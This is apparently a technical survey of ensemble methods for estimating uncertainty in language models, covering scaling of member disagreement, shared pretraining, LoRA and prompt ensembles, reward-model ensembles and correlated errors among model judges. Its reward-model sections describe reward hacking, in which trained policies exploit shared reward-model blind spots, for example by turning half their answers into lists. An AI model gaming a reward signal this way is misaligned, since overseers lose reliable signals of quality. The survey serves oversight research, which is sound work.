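An ensemble of M members takes M full training runs, and each prediction takes M forward passes. For five copies of a 7-billion-weight model, the weights alone fill 70 gigabytes instead of 14. The members never interact during training, so a developer with five times the chips can train them all at once. A developer with a fixed amount of compute has to make them smaller. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the number of training tokens, and the most efficient allocation increases both in proportion. If a company split the compute for one frontier model among five models it could compare,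 each would therefore have about 45% of the weights (1/√5) and train on 45% of the data.

### Two members and a treaty

In return, the developer gets a measure of disagreement. Write q_m for member m's probabilities over the possible answers y, and q̄ for their average. The entropy of the average is

H(q̄) = −Σ_y q̄(y) ln q̄(y) = (1/M) Σ_m [ −Σ_y q_m(y) ln q̄(y) ]

The second step just writes out the first q̄(y) as an average over members. Each term in square brackets is the expected log loss of the pooled prediction if answers really followed member m's probabilities. That loss equals the member's own entropy plus its KL divergence from the pool, so

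H(q̄) = (1/M) Σ_m H(q_m) + (1/M) Σ_m KL(q_m ‖ q̄)

Pooled entropy is mean member entropy plus disagreement. Some papers call the disagreement term mutual information, because it measures how much an observer would learn about the answer, on average, from finding out which member produced it. Others call it BALD, for Bayesian active learning by disagreement.

Suppose two members each give a probability that the obscure treaty has an odd date.

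| Members' probabilities | Pooled probability | Pooled entropy (nats) | Mean member entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0 |

The first two pairs make the same prediction and differ only in how their uncertainty splits between disagreement and mean member entropy. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, note that earlier work treats disagreement as epistemic uncertainty and mean member entropy as aleatoric. That reading is right for the fair coin but wrong for the treaty if neither member's training text mentioned it, because both members then give 0.5 out of ignorance and the formula still assigns all of the uncertainty to chance. The problem is worse for the third pair if both members learned a wrong date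 from the same web page, because they are then confidently wrong and disagreement is again zero. The formula can't reveal these shared errors, however many members the developer adds.

### Groups that average away their differences

Disagreement between models can also vanish without the models learning anything new. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, calls this epistemic uncertainty collapse and proves that it happens in an ensemble whose members are themselves ensembles.

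Suppose half of a large population of trained networks give the odd date a probability of 0.9 and the other half give it 0.1. Single networks drawn from this population disagree by 0.37 nats. If we instead draw groups of 100 networks and average the predictions within each group, the averages cluster around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.04. The disagreement between groups is then only about 0.003 nats, even though the date is as unknown as before.

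In the general proof, disagreement among all the networks again equals disagreement between groups plus average disagreement within groups. As the groups grow, each one becomes more like the whole population, so the within-group part approaches the total and the between-group part approaches zero.

Kirsch demonstrated this with 24 ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, which he divided into ever larger groups, from 24 single networks to two groups of twelve. He tested them on photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of CIFAR-10's classes. Disagreement between groups on these photographs fell as the groups grew, and it became slightly less useful for telling house numbers from ordinary test images. Part of the fall in disagreement comes from the design, since two groups give a smaller and noisier estimate than 24 networks.

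More surprisingly, something similar happened without explicit groups. Kirsch trained ensembles of ten small networks on handwritten digits and widened their hidden layers by factors of up to 128. Accuracy barely changed, but disagreement fell, both on digits and on pictures of clothing that the networks had never seen. The average gap in disagreement between clothing and digits shrank from 0.19 to 0.10, yet disagreement separated the two slightly better, with the AUROC rising from 0.82 to 0.85. The absolute size of the disagreement became misleading, because a developer who set an alarm threshold on the narrow networks and kept it for the wide ones would miss more of the clothing. At every width, the entropy of the averaged prediction separated the pictures slightly better than disagreement did.

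Kirsch proposes that a wide network is already an ensemble. Its layers add up the contributions of many units, much as an ensemble averages its members, so several wide networks would differ little, just as the averages of several large groups would. Theory about infinitely wide networks is consistent with this. Under certain conditions, training takes them all to the same function whatever their starting weights, so they would not disagree even if there were little training data.

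To look for the hidden ensemble, Kirsch trained ten masks, each of which keeps some of the weights of one wide digit classifier and drops the rest. The ten sub-networks disagreed nearly as much as ten separately trained networks. This suggests a hidden ensemble, but the training rewarded the masks for being different, so it might have produced disagreement in any network large enough to contain ten working sub-networks. Kirsch says the experiments are consistent with internal averaging but do not establish it.

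### The visible and invisible parts of the loss

A fall in disagreement between models is harmless if their ignorance falls just as fast. Checking this requires measuring both in the same models, which Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo did for next-token prediction in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (November 2026).

They start from the log loss L of a language model. Part of it, E, is irreducible, because even a perfect predictor cannot always know which word a writer will choose next. The rest is reducible, and they treat it as the model's epistemic uncertainty. This is exact only for a calibrated model, since reducible loss also includes any calibration error. To check for this error, they fitted corrections to the probabilities of 45 public models, and the best correction lowered the log loss by less than 0.34%.

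The reducible loss of an average ensemble member then splits into two parts:

L̄ − E = [L̄ − L(pool)] + [L(pool) − E]

where L̄ is the members' average loss and L(pool) is the loss of their combined prediction. The first bracket is what pooling recovers, which they call the visible part. The second is the error that remains in the pool, the invisible part. It includes everything the members get wrong together, whether because the whole model family is too small to represent the right answer or because they all trained on the same text.

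Most of the analysis combines the members' predictions by averaging their log probabilities and rescaling, instead of averaging the probabilities. With this rule, the part of the uncertainty that shows up as disagreement depends only on the members' predictions, so it can be computed without knowing the right answer.

Suppose the treaty's date is even. Since the date is fixed, E is zero. If the two members assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to odd, their losses are 2.30 and 0.11, an average of 1.20. The pool assigns 0.5, for a loss of 0.69. Pooling therefore lowers the loss by 0.51, or 42% of the average, so 42% of the members' ignorance shows up as disagreement. If both members assign 0.9 to odd, the average loss and the pool's loss are both 2.30, and none of their ignorance shows up as disagreement.

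Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured the two parts on web pages collected in August 2026, chosen to limit overlap with the models' training data. They made 72 comparisons between public models and also trained a family of small models that predict text one character at a time. The cleanest evidence comes from families whose developers had trained the same model several times from different random seeds: Pythia, DataDecide (two versions, trained on C4 and Dolma) and Delphi. The members of the Qwen ensembles are less closely matched, since each ensemble pairs a Qwen2.5 model with a Qwen3 model of similar size.

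In every family, both parts shrink roughly as powers of the number of parameters N, the visible part as N^(−γ) and the invisible part as N^(−α), with α larger than γ.

| Family | Sizes fitted | Visible exponent γ | Invisible exponent α | Projected visible share at 1 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 70 million to 405 million | 0.20 | 0.29 | 19% (12–23%) |
| DataDecide, C4 | 76 million to 1.3 billion | 0.16 | 0.24 | 17% (10–20%) |
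| DataDecide, Dolma | 191 million to 1.3 billion | 0.15 | 0.26 | 19% (11–23%) |
| Qwen2.5 with Qwen3 | 0.5 billion to 15 billion | 0.12 | 0.28 | 33% (17–42%) |
| Delphi | 0.4 billion to 9.7 billion | 0.20 | 0.33 | 20% (11–25%) |
| Character models | 0.9 million to 170 million | 0.08 | 0.17 | 13% (11–14%) |

The Pythia row rests on only three sizes, and adding two smaller ones lowers its visible exponent to 0.14.

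For example, suppose that γ = 0.15, α = 0.28, and 10% of the reducible loss is visible as disagreement at 1 billion parameters. Out of 100 units of loss, 10 are then visible and 90 invisible. At 100 billion parameters, the visible part falls to 10 × 100^(−0.15) = 5.0 units and the invisible part to 90 × 100^(−0.28) = 24.8. The visible share rises to about 17%, although disagreement halves. On the same assumptions, the share would not reach one half until about 20 quadrillion parameters.

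In language models, the loss that disagreement misses seems to shrink faster than disagreement does, so Kirsch's worry that the signal disappears while ignorance remains does not quite describe them. But disagreement reflects only a small share of what these models could still learn about the next token. In the largest Delphi models, with 9.7 billion parameters, that share is about 13% on the central estimate of E, and between 9% and 14% across the range that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues consider plausible. The 13% already includes an upward correction for ensemble size, because three members show less disagreement than a very large number would.

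More training data has little effect on disagreement. In the character models, disagreement stayed nearly flat after about 25 bytes of training data per parameter. Longer context also had little effect after an initial drop over the first few words. Token difficulty matters more. As models grow, disagreement falls quickly on easy tokens and becomes concentrated on hard ones, which may be why the overall decline is so slow. Disagreement was mostly higher on chess games, chemical formulas, folk tunes and formal proofs than on web text, and it again fell roughly as a power of model size.

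An overseer also needs to know where the models are ignorant. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues used a stronger model as a stand-in for the truth and measured how far the members' predictions diverged from it at 1,280 positions in the text. At the largest sizes tested in the four public families, disagreement between members explained 27% to 54% of the variation in that error, compared with 10% to 27% for a single model's entropy. A probe trained to predict the error from one model's activations did worse than either. In the character models, though, entropy predicted the error better than disagreement at every size.

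These results favour disagreement, but the stand-in for the Qwen pairs was Qwen2.5-72B, a larger model from the same family as half the models it was used to judge, so any mistake it shared with them was counted as knowledge.

### How far to trust the trend

The growth in the visible share depends on the irreducible loss E, whose value is unknown. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimate it at 0.317 nats per byte of text, with a range from 0.260 to 0.334. The top of the range is the loss of DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, the best of the models they ran on this text, because the irreducible loss can't exceed a loss that some model has already achieved. The bottom comes from fitting the power laws, so it depends on the assumption that those laws hold.

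If E were zero, the trend would reverse, and the visible share would shrink with size in all four families of independently trained public models. Zero is implausible because writers make choices that no reader could predict. The trend reverses when E falls below a threshold between 0.14 and 0.20 nats per byte, depending on the family. For that to happen, the true value of E would have to be at least 39% below the best loss measured so far. That would be a large gap, but the fits alone cannot rule it out, and neither can the exponents for disagreement, because they do not depend on E.

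The projections above may also assume the wrong curve. They fit separate power laws to the visible and invisible parts of the reducible loss, whereas researchers usually fit one power law to the total. Both approaches fit the measured losses about equally well. But if the total followed the usual law and the visible part kept falling at its slower fitted rate, the visible part would eventually exceed the total, which is impossible. At least one of the laws must therefore fail at some size, and the largest independently trained members in the fits are about a hundred times smaller than the trillion-parameter models in the projections.

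All the fitted families are also base models that predict running text. Their reducible loss covers spelling, style and phrasing as well as facts, so a visible share of 13% does not mean that disagreement would flag 13% of an assistant's false statements. The share for factual questions alone might be higher or lower.

### Would one larger model do better?

An ensemble should be compared with a single larger model trained with the same total compute. In the worked example, a very large ensemble of 1-billion-parameter models would show 10 units of disagreement. A pair shows about half of that, so pooling two models saves 5 units. A single 2-billion-parameter model, trained on the same data with the same total compute as the pair, saves about 17. At 100 billion parameters per member, pooling a pair saves 2.5 units and doubling the model's size saves 4.9. The gap narrows as models grow, but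 the pair doesn't save more than the larger model until each member has about 40 trillion parameters.

The measurements agree with the direction of this calculation. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that most ensembles still had a higher loss than one larger model on the same budget, though the gap generally narrowed as model size increased. Their estimates of the size at which pairs would overtake single models span extremely wide ranges. For Pythia, with the data held fixed, the estimate is between 3 trillion and 1,600 trillion parameters per member. For DataDecide, at equal training compute, it is between 20 billion and 750 billion, a range that includes the sizes of models already in use.

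In one of their comparisons, the result depended on how the budgets were matched. A pair of 371-million-parameter DataDecide models beat a single 759-million-parameter model trained on the same amount of text, but only tied with a 598-million-parameter model trained on more text with the same total compute as the pair. On the specialised material, such as chess and chemistry, many ensembles won outright.

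#### The case against ensembles

Abe and colleagues argued in 2022 that a suitable single model can match an ensemble in both accuracy and uncertainty estimates. They tested image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. As expected, ensemble members disagreed more on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones, but each member was also less confident on the unfamiliar images. When individual members were equally unsure about familiar and unfamiliar images, they disagreed almost equally on both. Their disagreement therefore added little information beyond how unsure a typical member was.

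Abe and colleagues then compared an ensemble of four small networks with one wider network that had the same Brier score, 0.084 on ordinary test images and 0.210 on a newly collected set. The improvement on each image from pooling the small networks correlated with the improvement from switching to the wide one, at 0.81 on the ordinary images and 0.76 on the new ones. They concluded that disagreement estimates how much a larger model would improve the prediction.

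This seems to conflict with Ravanbakhsh and colleagues, who hold that disagreement does not reveal errors caused by limited model size. Both can be right, because the correlation reflects which images improve, not how much they improve. Disagreement may identify the inputs where a bigger model would help but greatly understate the total benefit.

The two papers differ more sharply on whether disagreement works better than a single model's confidence, and the difference between their tasks probably explains much of this. A picture of a truck has one correct label, so a classifier's uncertainty nearly always reflects a lack of knowledge. In ordinary prose, many next words are reasonable, so a language model's entropy is high even if the model has learned the distribution of text perfectly. Entropy is therefore a poor measure of missing knowledge in text, and disagreement adds more information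 than it does for images. If so, the image results are not a reason to avoid ensembles for open-ended text, though they might apply to multiple-choice questions, which are more like image classification.

Theory also supports using a single model. Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, studied simple models that keep a layer of random features fixed and train only the weights on top. If each model has more features than it needs to fit its data and is trained without regularisation (a penalty on large weights), an infinite ensemble makes exactly the same predictions as one infinitely wide model. With a small penalty, the predictions are approximately the same. The predictions of finite ensembles quickly approach those of a single model with the same total number of parameters.

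#### When the text runs out

The best evidence for ensembles comes from a setting where the penalty is large. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how to train a language model when computing power is plentiful but text is scarce. They cite estimates that pretraining compute grows fourfold each year while the supply of web text grows by 3%. To simulate this shortage, they trained their models on only 200 million tokens, with no limit on how often the tokens could be repeated. Their models had between 150 million and 1.4 billion parameters, although the usual rule of about 20 tokens per parameter suggests that 200 million tokens are enough for only 10 million parameters.

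With ordinary settings, such oversized models memorised the text and eventually got worse as they grew. Raising the penalty on large weights to as much as 30 times the standard value prevented this, and loss then fell steadily with size. The researchers extended the fitted curves to estimate the lowest loss each approach could reach on this text.

| Approach, on 200 million tokens | Estimated limit of the loss |
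|---|---|
| One ever-larger model with a strong penalty | 3.43 |
| Ever more models of 300 million parameters | 3.34 |
| The same, with settings tuned for the ensemble | 3.27 |
| More models and larger ones together | 3.17 |

The limits are extrapolations, and the last one extrapolates over both ensemble size, from at most five members, and model size, from four sizes. The comparison in the second row also has direct support, because an actual ensemble of just three 300-million-parameter models did better than 3.43. However, ensembles of 150-million-parameter models had a worse limit than the single large model, so adding members is worthwhile only once they reach a certain size.

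Kim and colleagues found that members of a large ensemble should each be trained for more passes over the text, with a weaker regularization penalty, than is best for a single model. Each member then overfits more, but in a different way, so averaging their outputs cancels much of the error. The researchers suggest that a single network tends to learn one of several useful patterns in the data, while separately trained networks learn different ones.

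Forcing ensemble members to differ works less well. When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues rewarded one member of a pair for differing from the other, disagreement rose to between 2.3 and 2.7 times its former level, but the members' average loss also rose, offsetting between 93% and 106% of the gain in disagreement. The pairs had shared most of their training, which limited how different they could become.

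Whether an ensemble is more accurate than one larger model depends largely on how much fresh training text is left. One larger model usually makes better use of a given budget while fresh text remains, but once the text is used up, a larger model approaches a limit that an ensemble can pass. Kim and colleagues show a case in which no single model trained by the same recipe could match the ensemble. Their result doesn't refute Abe and colleagues, who compared ensembles with single models of equal performance and left the question of budgets open.

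Kim and colleagues measured how well the ensemble predicted text, but did not test whether disagreement among its members was informative. To get most of the ensemble's accuracy without running every member, they generated text from eight 300-million-parameter models and trained one new model of the same size on a mixture of that text and the original. Its loss was 3.36, compared with 3.32 for the eight together and 3.57 for the best single model of that size trained in the usual way, so it kept 83% of the improvement with an eighth of the compute needed to run the ensemble. But the new model makes only one prediction for each token, so a developer who wants to know where the eight disagreed still has to run all of them.

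## What is lost when ensemble members share one pretrained model?

Few developers can afford to pretrain several large models just to compare them, so most compare variants of one pretrained model. In late branching, the developer saves a model partway through training and continues from that point several times, with the remaining text in a different order each time. In a LoRA ensemble, the members are separate adapters on one frozen model. A prompt ensemble needs no retraining, because the developer asks one model the same question under several differently worded instructions.

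| Ensemble | What differs between members | What all members share |
|---|---|---|
| Independent runs | Starting weights and order of the text | Architecture and source of the text |
| Late branching | Order of the text after the branch | Everything learned before the branch |
| LoRA ensemble | Adapter's starting weights and order of the fine-tuning data | All pretrained weights |
| Prompt ensemble | Wording of the instructions | All weights |

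The original argument for LoRA ensembles was that they save memory. In *LoRA ensembles for large language model fine-tuning*, Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph (2023) point out that five large language models often can't be kept in memory at once. In *Uncertainty quantification in fine-tuned LLMs using LoRA ensembles*, Balabanov and Linander (2024) trained rank-8 adapters with 3.4 million weights each for Mistral-7B, which has 7 billion weights. Five of these adapters take up 34 megabytes, compared with about 14 gigabytes for the model itself. The saving in computation is smaller, because each adapter still needs its own run through the network for every answer.

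Prompt ensembles suit people who can only send queries to a model. *Bayesian Prompt Ensembles* (Tonolini, Aletras and colleagues, 2024) takes several instructions with the same meaning, learns a weight for each from a small labelled set, and computes a weighted average of the model's probabilities. On classification tasks, this method was significantly better calibrated than the methods it was compared with. But only the wording varies between ensemble members. If the model has only weakly learned a treaty's date, rewording the question may produce different dates, but if it has firmly learned a wrong date, it will probably give that date however the question is worded.

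### The price of a shared start

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured how much disagreement late branching removes. They trained small character models on 200 bytes of text per parameter and branched each one after 1, 5, 25 and 125 bytes per parameter. A branch updated all its weights and read the same remaining text as its parent, in a new order. They compared each parent and branch with two runs that had different starting weights and a different text order from the beginning. If b is the amount of text before the branch and T the total, the share of disagreement lost is roughly

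0.857 × (b/T)^0.445

Branching an eighth of the way through training loses about 34% of the disagreement between ensemble members, branching halfway loses 63%, and branching with a tenth of the run left loses 82%. The compute savings are proportionally smaller. Two models that branch halfway use one and a half full runs of compute instead of two, which saves 25%, and five models use three instead of five, which saves 40%.

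Much of the difference between two runs therefore seems to arise early in training. The weights follow the same pattern, as the correlation between the final weights of parent and branch was 0.37 to 0.58 for the earliest branch and 0.94 to 0.97 for the latest. This is also a problem for SWAG, which samples from the weights that a single run passes through near its end.

The law is based on one parent and one independent run at each model size, and the largest model had 170 million parameters. When b equals T, it predicts that 86% of disagreement is lost, but the correct figure is 100% because two copies of one finished model cannot disagree. Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples is very close to this case, so the law is a poor guide to how much disagreement remains after such fine-tuning. Larger models may also lose less disagreement than smaller ones. At the latest branch point, the share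 retained on held-out web text rose from 25% at 2.7 million parameters to 38% at 170 million.

### Adapters against full fine-tuning

To test LoRA, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues froze the same parent models after 125 bytes of training text per parameter and trained two adapters on the rest of the text. The paired adapters disagreed 9% to 18% as much as independent runs. On recent web pages, they disagreed a quarter to half as much as branches that updated all their weights. Higher-rank adapters predicted text better, but even the largest disagreed less than half as much as the full branches. Pooling two adapters also gave a higher loss than continuing to train the one full model. The adapters used a fresh optimiser with different settings, so the low rank may not explain the whole gap.

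In *LoRA-Ensemble*, Mühlematter, Halbheer and colleagues (2024) seem to have found the opposite. Their LoRA ensembles were much better calibrated than ensembles of fully fine-tuned networks, and usually at least as accurate.

| Test | Fully fine-tuned members: accuracy, calibration error | LoRA members: accuracy, calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (everyday objects, 16 members) | 79.8%, 0.100 | 82.5%, 0.035 |
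| Skin lesions (16 members) | 85.8%, 0.105 | 88.0%, 0.037 |
| Plant and animal species (4 members) | 49.6%, 0.199 | 49.3%, 0.045 |

On the skin lesions, the LoRA members also disagreed with each other more often than the fully fine-tuned ones did. But every network in the table started from the same pretrained model, so the table compares two ways of fine-tuning that model and cannot show how much more disagreement independent pretraining would have produced. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues note this difference in baselines, which resolves most of the apparent conflict.

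The two papers still report opposite results when they compare adapters with full training from a single shared checkpoint. One possible reason is the amount and kind of training after the split. The character models continued training on ordinary text for more than a third of their run, which gave the fully trained branches time to drift apart. Mühlematter and colleagues were adapting networks to a new task. Their fully fine-tuned members stayed close to the pretrained weights, while the adapters added strong new directions that were almost unrelated from one member to the next. No experiment has yet separated these explanations.

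Some of the gain in calibration also has little to do with ensembling. On CIFAR-100, a single network with one adapter had a calibration error of 0.014, compared with 0.035 for the ensemble of sixteen. Combining the members' predictions raised accuracy more than confidence, which left the ensemble underconfident.

Results with language models are mixed. Balabanov and Linander trained five adapters on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions. As training went on, the adapters became overconfident about different answers, so pooling their predictions considerably reduced the log loss. On science and social science questions from MMLU, an exam-style test, pooling made no significant difference. They attribute this to small training sets, which the adapters overfitted before learning anything general.

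Their disagreement scores can miss ignorance that the adapters share. Many of the science questions that the CommonsenseQA adapters got wrong had high entropy but little disagreement, which means that the adapters were unsure in the same way. Adapters trained on science questions disagreed more about new science questions than about the other two subjects. If disagreement measured unfamiliarity, it should have been lowest on the subject they were trained on. Balabanov and Linander suggest that the science questions are harder for the model to learn.

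### Rewarding members for differing

If shared pretraining makes ensemble members too similar, a developer can try to push them apart. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tried rewarding a branch for disagreeing with its parent, but gained almost nothing overall. Their tests of different reward strengths on one small model show why. Losses are in bits per byte.

| Pair | Members' average loss | Disagreement | Pool's loss |
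|---|---|---|---|
| Late branch, no reward | 1.5421 | 0.0075 | 1.5346 |
| Late branch, half reward | 1.5447 | 0.0110 | 1.5337 |
| Late branch, full reward | 1.5544 | 0.0204 | 1.5340 |
| Independent runs | 1.5421 | 0.0303 | 1.5118 |

The independent pair disagreed four times as much as the ordinary branched pair, without its members being any worse. Independent runs differ because each makes its own mistakes, and averaging removes those mistakes. A branch rewarded for departing from its parent's predictions will often have to depart from good ones. With the full reward, the pooled prediction was slightly worse than that of an ordinary branched pair when the developer averaged probabilities in the usual way.

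Cordero-Encinar and colleagues train LoRA adapters with a gentler, adjustable objective, under which each training example mostly updates the adapters that already explain it well. Suppose two adapters give the right answer probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. At one end of the objective's range, which is ordinary variational training, both learn equally from the example. At the other end, the first gets 80% of the learning signal and the second 20%, and midway the split is two to one. The objective encourages adapters to differ only where that helps to explain the data. However, an adapter may be weak on the dataset as a whole and useful only as part of the group, and all the adapters still depend on what the frozen model learned.

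### Reward models with the same blind spots

Shared errors do the most damage when training can exploit them, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where a language model (the policy) is trained to score highly on a reward model. If the reward model overrates some kind of answer, the policy will learn to produce more of it, which researchers call reward hacking. According to *RewardUQ* (2026), ensembles are the main way to estimate a reward model's uncertainty.

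In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five small reward models from one pretrained model, changing only the random seed. They used a much larger reward model in place of human raters, so they could check any answer's true score. They compared three ways of combining the five scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. The example below uses invented scores and a multiple of 0.5.

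| Scores for an answer | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.72 |
| 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Unlike the two cautious rules, the mean ranks the second answer above the first, because one reward model scores it highly. If the third answer is bad but all five models overrate it, none of the rules helps. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) shows that all three rules are limits or approximations of one formula, −β ln E[e^(−r/β)], where r is a member's score, E averages over the members and β sets the degree of caution. When every member gives the same score, the formula returns that score for any β.

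Coste and colleagues sampled up to 12,500 answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest combined score. With a quarter of the training labels deliberately flipped, ensembles improved the true score of the chosen answers by up to about 75% over single reward models. Under the cautious rules, sampling more answers never lowered the true score. In reinforcement learning, those rules also needed a small penalty for drifting from the original model, but a single reward model needed a penalty twenty times as large, which hurt performance.

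Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used real human preferences and tested whether pretraining matters. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, and fine-tuned each of them five times as a reward model. The resulting 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. When each had to pick the best of 16 answers, however, two with different pretraining seeds chose differently more than half the time. In the largest size, ensembles of five produced these win rates for summaries against the original model's, as judged by a bigger reward model:

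| Reward model | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single | 85.3% |
| Five fine-tuning seeds, one pretraining run | 87.3% |
| Five pretraining seeds | 90.0% |

In *Helping or Herding?*, the gain from ensembling was more than twice as large when members were pretrained separately as when they shared one pretrained model. When the language model PaLM 2 was used as a different judge, separate pretraining kept its advantage on summaries, but there was no significant difference between the two kinds of ensemble in picking helpful chat answers. The paper is still the best direct test of how much is lost in practice by sharing a pretraining run. A result in *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) is consistent with it: one reward model with three output layers worked about as well as three separately fine-tuned models, which suggests that separate fine-tuning adds little variety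 beyond the last layer.

Even ensembles whose members were pretrained separately shared weaknesses. In the helpfulness data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were lists, but after training against the ensemble, about half of the policy's answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length and copied more from the source. When the reward was for factual accuracy, they instead became short and left out numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues think that ensemble members disagree usefully near the boundary between good and bad answers, but that training pushes the policy toward answers very unlike those in the preference data, where all the members extrapolate in the same wrong way.

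A small error shared by all the reward models can greatly change a policy's answers. The policy that best meets the training objective multiplies the original model's probability for each answer by e^(r/λ) and then rescales, where r is the reward and λ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original model. Suppose 8% of the original model's answers are lists, lists are no better than other answers, and all five reward models give them a bonus of 0.24. With λ at 0.1, the odds of a list rise by a factor of e^2.4, or about 11, and lists make up 49% of answers. If only one of the five gives the bonus, the average bonus is 0.048 and lists rise to only 12%.

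Adding more reward models with the shared quirk does not remove it. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove that as an ensemble grows, the policy trained on its mean score approaches the one that would result from the members' average bias. The remaining difference shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of members. This convergence guarantees success if the members are right on average, but if they descend from one pretrained model, the policy may converge just as reliably on a mistake they share.

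The two sets of experiments differ more in tone than in substance. Coste and colleagues' simulated rater was a neural network, and its preferences may be easier for other networks to imitate than people's. They also found reward hacking when they used reinforcement learning without the drift penalty, even with the cautious rules.

### Models from different companies

Pooling models from different developers avoids shared weights, but the models still share a good deal of web text and have similar architectures. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models pick the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. On questions with four options, random wrong guesses would match a third of the time. Errors were substantially more correlated between models that shared a developer or base architecture, so mixing developers does help. But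 errors were also more correlated between models that were individually accurate, the ones an overseer would most want to use. This may be partly because the wrong answers that accurate models still choose are the most plausible ones. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) proposes a related measure that also accounts for the probabilities models assign.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Removing questions whose answers might have leaked into the training data made almost no difference. The paper concludes that asking all three models is only marginally more informative than asking one.

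That conclusion is probably too strong. A forecast's error depends on both what the forecaster knew and how the event turned out. Two perfect forecasters would give the same probability for every event, so their errors would have a correlation of 1 even though neither lacked any knowledge. Some of the 0.77 correlation therefore reflects chance in the outcomes and good information that the models share. The comparison with people is still striking, unless the human forecasters were much noisier.

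Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, use a standard formula to convert such correlations into a number of independent judges. If J judges have equally variable errors with an average correlation of ρ, averaging them reduces the variance as much as

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent judges would. Three forecasters with a correlation of 0.77 are worth 1.2 independent ones, and no number of them would be worth more than 1.3. At the human correlation of 0.2, three are worth 2.1. In a small test of their own, Afrin and Shihab found that four reward models were worth about 1.5. They measured the errors against another learned judge, however, and prove that any noise in such a reference looks exactly like an error that all the judges share, so the true number may be higher.

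Averaging still helped. When five of these judges picked among 32 attempts at a school maths problem, they chose a correct one 10% of the time, 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges did on average. Weighting the judges in more sophisticated ways did not clearly beat the plain mean. The model making the attempts solved only 3% of problems, so this result is limited evidence about stronger models.

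Correlations between pairs also don't show how often all the judges fail at once, which an overseer would want to know. Suppose three judges each get half of their answers wrong, and the errors of any two are uncorrelated. All three might fail together on a quarter of the questions, or on none. Afrin and Shihab cite Chen (2026), which makes this point about language models in general.

The judges' scores alone cannot show whether all the judges overrate an answer. If every judge gives an answer 3 points too many, the scores are the same as if the answer were 3 points better and the judges were right, so no statistic computed from the scores can distinguish the two cases. Someone has to check a sample of answers by other means. Afrin and Shihab use such checks to derive a bound on how far a panel can overrate the answer it picks. On maths problems with known solutions, 80 pairs of checked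 answers gave a bound too loose to rule anything out, and they estimate that a useful bound would need about 100,000 pairs.

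## Do a language model's own probabilities say how likely its answer is to be true?

A language model computes a probability for every token it writes, so a single model provides a kind of uncertainty estimate without a posterior or an ensemble. But pretraining fits those probabilities to human text, while a user wants the probability that a claim is true. The two can differ greatly, even in a model that predicts text perfectly.

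One cause is that a model splits its probability among different wordings of the same answer. A model that is certain about the capital of France might give 40% to "Paris", 30% to "It's Paris" and 30% to "The capital of France is Paris". No single wording gets more than 40%, although all three are right.

An answer's probability also depends on its length. It is the product of the tokens' probabilities, so it shrinks as the answer grows. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a five-token answer has a probability of 0.59 and a twenty-token answer 0.12. Researchers often average the log probability per token instead, which gives both answers the same score. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) write in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* that this correction has had some success in practice but has little theoretical justification.

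Common misconceptions are harder to deal with. If most web pages that mention the obscure treaty repeat a wrong date, a good model of text will give that date a high probability, and regrouping its answers or rescaling their probabilities will not reveal the mistake. A correct answer can also get a low probability because people write about it less. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a request to name one princess in the film *Frozen*, and reports 188 matches for Elsa and 91 for Anna in English Wikipedia. A model that reproduced those frequencies would give Anna a probability of only 33%, though Anna is certainly a correct answer.

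### Lettered options and P(True)

Base models are still well calibrated on some tasks. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested Anthropic models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. The prompt labelled each option with a letter, so the answer was a single token, and wording and length no longer mattered. The probabilities of the letters closely matched the models' accuracy, and more closely for larger models and when the prompt included a few worked examples. The largest models were well calibrated even on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

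Much of the good calibration depended on the question format. When the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both fell, and even the largest model chose that option too rarely. A model can choose among listed options just by comparing how plausible they are, but to choose "none of the above" it has to judge whether each one is true, which is closer to what a user needs.

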